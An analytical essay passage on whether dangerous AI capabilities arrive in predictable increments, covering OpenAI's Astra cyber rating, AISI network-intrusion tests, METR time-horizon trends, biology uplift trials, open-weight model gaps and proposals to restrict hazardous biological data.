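In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Since reinforcement learning normally comes after mid-training, a check at that point could catch a jump caused by mid-training data well before release. These guidelines are early, and OpenAI is still working on a framework to put them into practice.

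The tests also have to bring out what the model can do. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, gives them the best tools available and treats the results of any single round as a lower bound on what the model might do in use. Its framework mentions fine-tuning as a suitable test if it plans to publish a model's parameters. A closed model that lacks only practice at a task could therefore score low, even though a modest amount of fine-tuning would reveal the ability.

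### How much warning OpenAI had about Astra

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra shows how little time there can be between a test result and a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had rated no earlier model above High.

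On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after tests "over the past few days" and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "a significant step up" in cyber capabilities.

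The tests detected the ability before release, but OpenAI had only 27 days between the first public warning and the launch. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated computer network. It has stronger defenses than the institute's earlier simulations, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

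That looks like a jump, but the underlying improvement could have been gradual, because solving a whole network is an all-or-nothing measure. Sol might have completed most of the steps and failed at one. OpenAI's August announcement also doesn't explain the improvement, so outsiders can't tell how much came from scale, data or longer training. For someone defending a network, the change from no successes to complete success matters whatever the cause.

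### Smooth averages and single skills

The best evidence that progress is predictable comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimate how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 50%. A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

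METR's time horizon for AI models was about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours and 50 minutes. In a November 2026 report on capabilities relevant to AI research, METR found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

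A steady trend over so many tasks gives a forecaster a reasonable idea of how capable the next models will be in general, and it counts against the view that AI progress is a series of unpredictable leaps.

But even this trend has changed speed. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. Over two years, the earlier rate gives a ninefold increase and the later rate a hundredfold increase. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The rate in METR's November report was still about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

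Steady growth in the average also doesn't rule out jumps in single skills. Suppose a test covers 100 equally weighted skills, and each goes from complete failure to complete success overnight. If two new skills appear every month, the average score rises by exactly two points a month. A forecaster could predict next month's average almost perfectly and still have no idea which two skills will appear. If one of the remaining skills is dangerous, the average is little help in predicting when it will appear.

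METR's tasks also come mostly from software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often take the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the benchmark measures software engineering. Software skill is relevant to cyberattacks, but the trend is much weaker evidence about biology, where a model may need facts that appear in very few documents. Hazardous skills that depend on rare training data need their own tests, even if the general trend is smooth.

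### Whether biology tests would give advance warning

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of weapons. It reaches the higher level if a well-funded team working on novel weapons could use it in place of one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whose expertise is now the main barrier.

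Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower level. In November 2026, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capabilities in advance.

The evidence on scarce data is a reason to doubt that tests of one model can predict the dangerous capabilities of the next. If only a few hundred people have some expertise, few documents are likely to explain it, so a model might fail to learn it at one size and learn it at the next. A test shows whether the current model has the knowledge, but not how close the next model is to learning it, because a model just below the threshold and one far below it can get the same score.

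Anthropic once tried to solve this with a safety margin. The first version of its policy called for tests strict enough to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that a passing model would still be safe after some further scaling. Anthropic (2026) says that evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer because it could not predict buffers with confidence. It considered the risk minimal at the time, since capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The 2024 revision replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates.

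Even a correct sixfold buffer is only valid if the training mixture stays the same. A developer could use up the whole buffer by adding well-chosen text, without using any more compute.

Fine-tuning and hints can give some warning of a skill that a model has nearly learned, such as planning an experiment, but for rare facts a developer would do better to search the training corpus. If hundreds of documents contain the specialist knowledge, a low score from the current model is not reassuring.

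### From knowledge to real harm

A model's test scores can jump without the model becoming much more dangerous. Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work as well as knowledge, and multiple-choice questions do not measure whether a model can help someone do that work.

Direct experiments are slow and expensive. CSET describes a trial by the RAND Corporation in which groups of researchers, some with access to a language model, spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks. The model did not seem to help, though the trial tested only planning and not laboratory work. It took place almost a year after the release of GPT-4, so if it had revealed a jump in capability, the public would already have had the model for months.

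To test practical skill, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This trial is better evidence about real-world danger than any written test, and it suggests that high scores on knowledge tests overstated what mid-2025 models could do for a beginner. But a trial of this size could miss a modest effect. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, so the chance of finishing is about 3%. If a model raises the chance on one step to 95% but doesn't help with the others, the chance of finishing rises to about 6%. With 76 people in each group, that would mean two or three successes without the model and four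 or five with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and the result concerns beginners. A skilled biologist who lacks only one piece of specialist knowledge could benefit much more from a model that has just acquired it. If that knowledge is rare in the training data, a capability jump would matter most for experts like this.

Success on a test is closer to real harm in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that breaks into a realistic simulated network has carried out most of the steps of a real attack, without needing a person with laboratory skills. A forecaster should therefore treat a jump in AISI's simulations as more urgent than an equally large jump on a biology quiz.

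### Open weights and what others can add

A developer that publishes a model's parameters, or weights, cannot control what data others use to train the model further. Open-weight models are usually somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, which gives governments and defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) estimated the gap at about three months in early December 2026, comparing China's Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

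If Epoch AI's gap holds, an open-weight model with Astra's cyber abilities would appear around March or April 2027. A developer or regulator can use this kind of estimate to set a deadline for fixing vulnerable systems.

But these gaps measure general progress, and a change in training data could close the gap in a single subject much sooner. The developer of an open model might include more text on that subject than the leading closed developers do, or keep material that a closed developer filtered out. The open model could then be months behind overall but ahead in one hazardous skill.

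The published scores also don't include the capabilities that fine-tuning could add, sometimes with very little data, so comparing only the original versions of two models would miss this risk. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should test the model after fine-tuning it on the best relevant data an attacker could plausibly get, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The risk can also grow after a model is released. If someone publishes a good dataset on a hazardous subject, anyone can use it to fine-tune any suitable existing open model. This requires no new model release or additional pretraining compute, so neither a compute threshold nor a rule about new releases would prompt an assessment. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

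### Restricting hazardous biological data

One proposed response is to keep most biological data open but require researchers to get approval to use the small part that is most useful for making pathogens more dangerous. That part might include detailed measurements of how mutations affect a virus's ability to spread or escape immunity.

The filtering experiments give this proposal some support. Leaving a small group of viral proteins out of the training data made a protein model much worse at predicting viruses, and recovering the lost performance was cheap only because the missing sequences were freely available. Cheap computing would be of little use to an attacker who could not get the data.

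The strongest objection to restricting data is that most protein sequences are already public and widely copied, so new restrictions would do little to keep them from a determined attacker. Controls make more sense for unpublished data, especially expensive laboratory measurements. They would also have to apply in many countries, since one unrestricted copy could undo them.

Restrictions would also hinder useful research. Data on how a virus escapes immunity can help people design vaccines as well as weapons, and a slow approval process could delay work during an outbreak. Smaller laboratories might find it harder to meet the requirements than large companies would. Deciding what to restrict is also difficult. In the protein study, the effect of filtering varied widely between virus families, so a list based on which viruses seem most dangerous might include data that makes little difference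 to a model and leave out data that matters more.

Restricting access to hazardous data could even make forecasting harder, because safety testers need that data to find out what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning a model. Without it, they might underestimate the danger. Any system of controlled access would therefore have to include independent evaluators as well as biologists, and give the evaluators secure computers for their tests.
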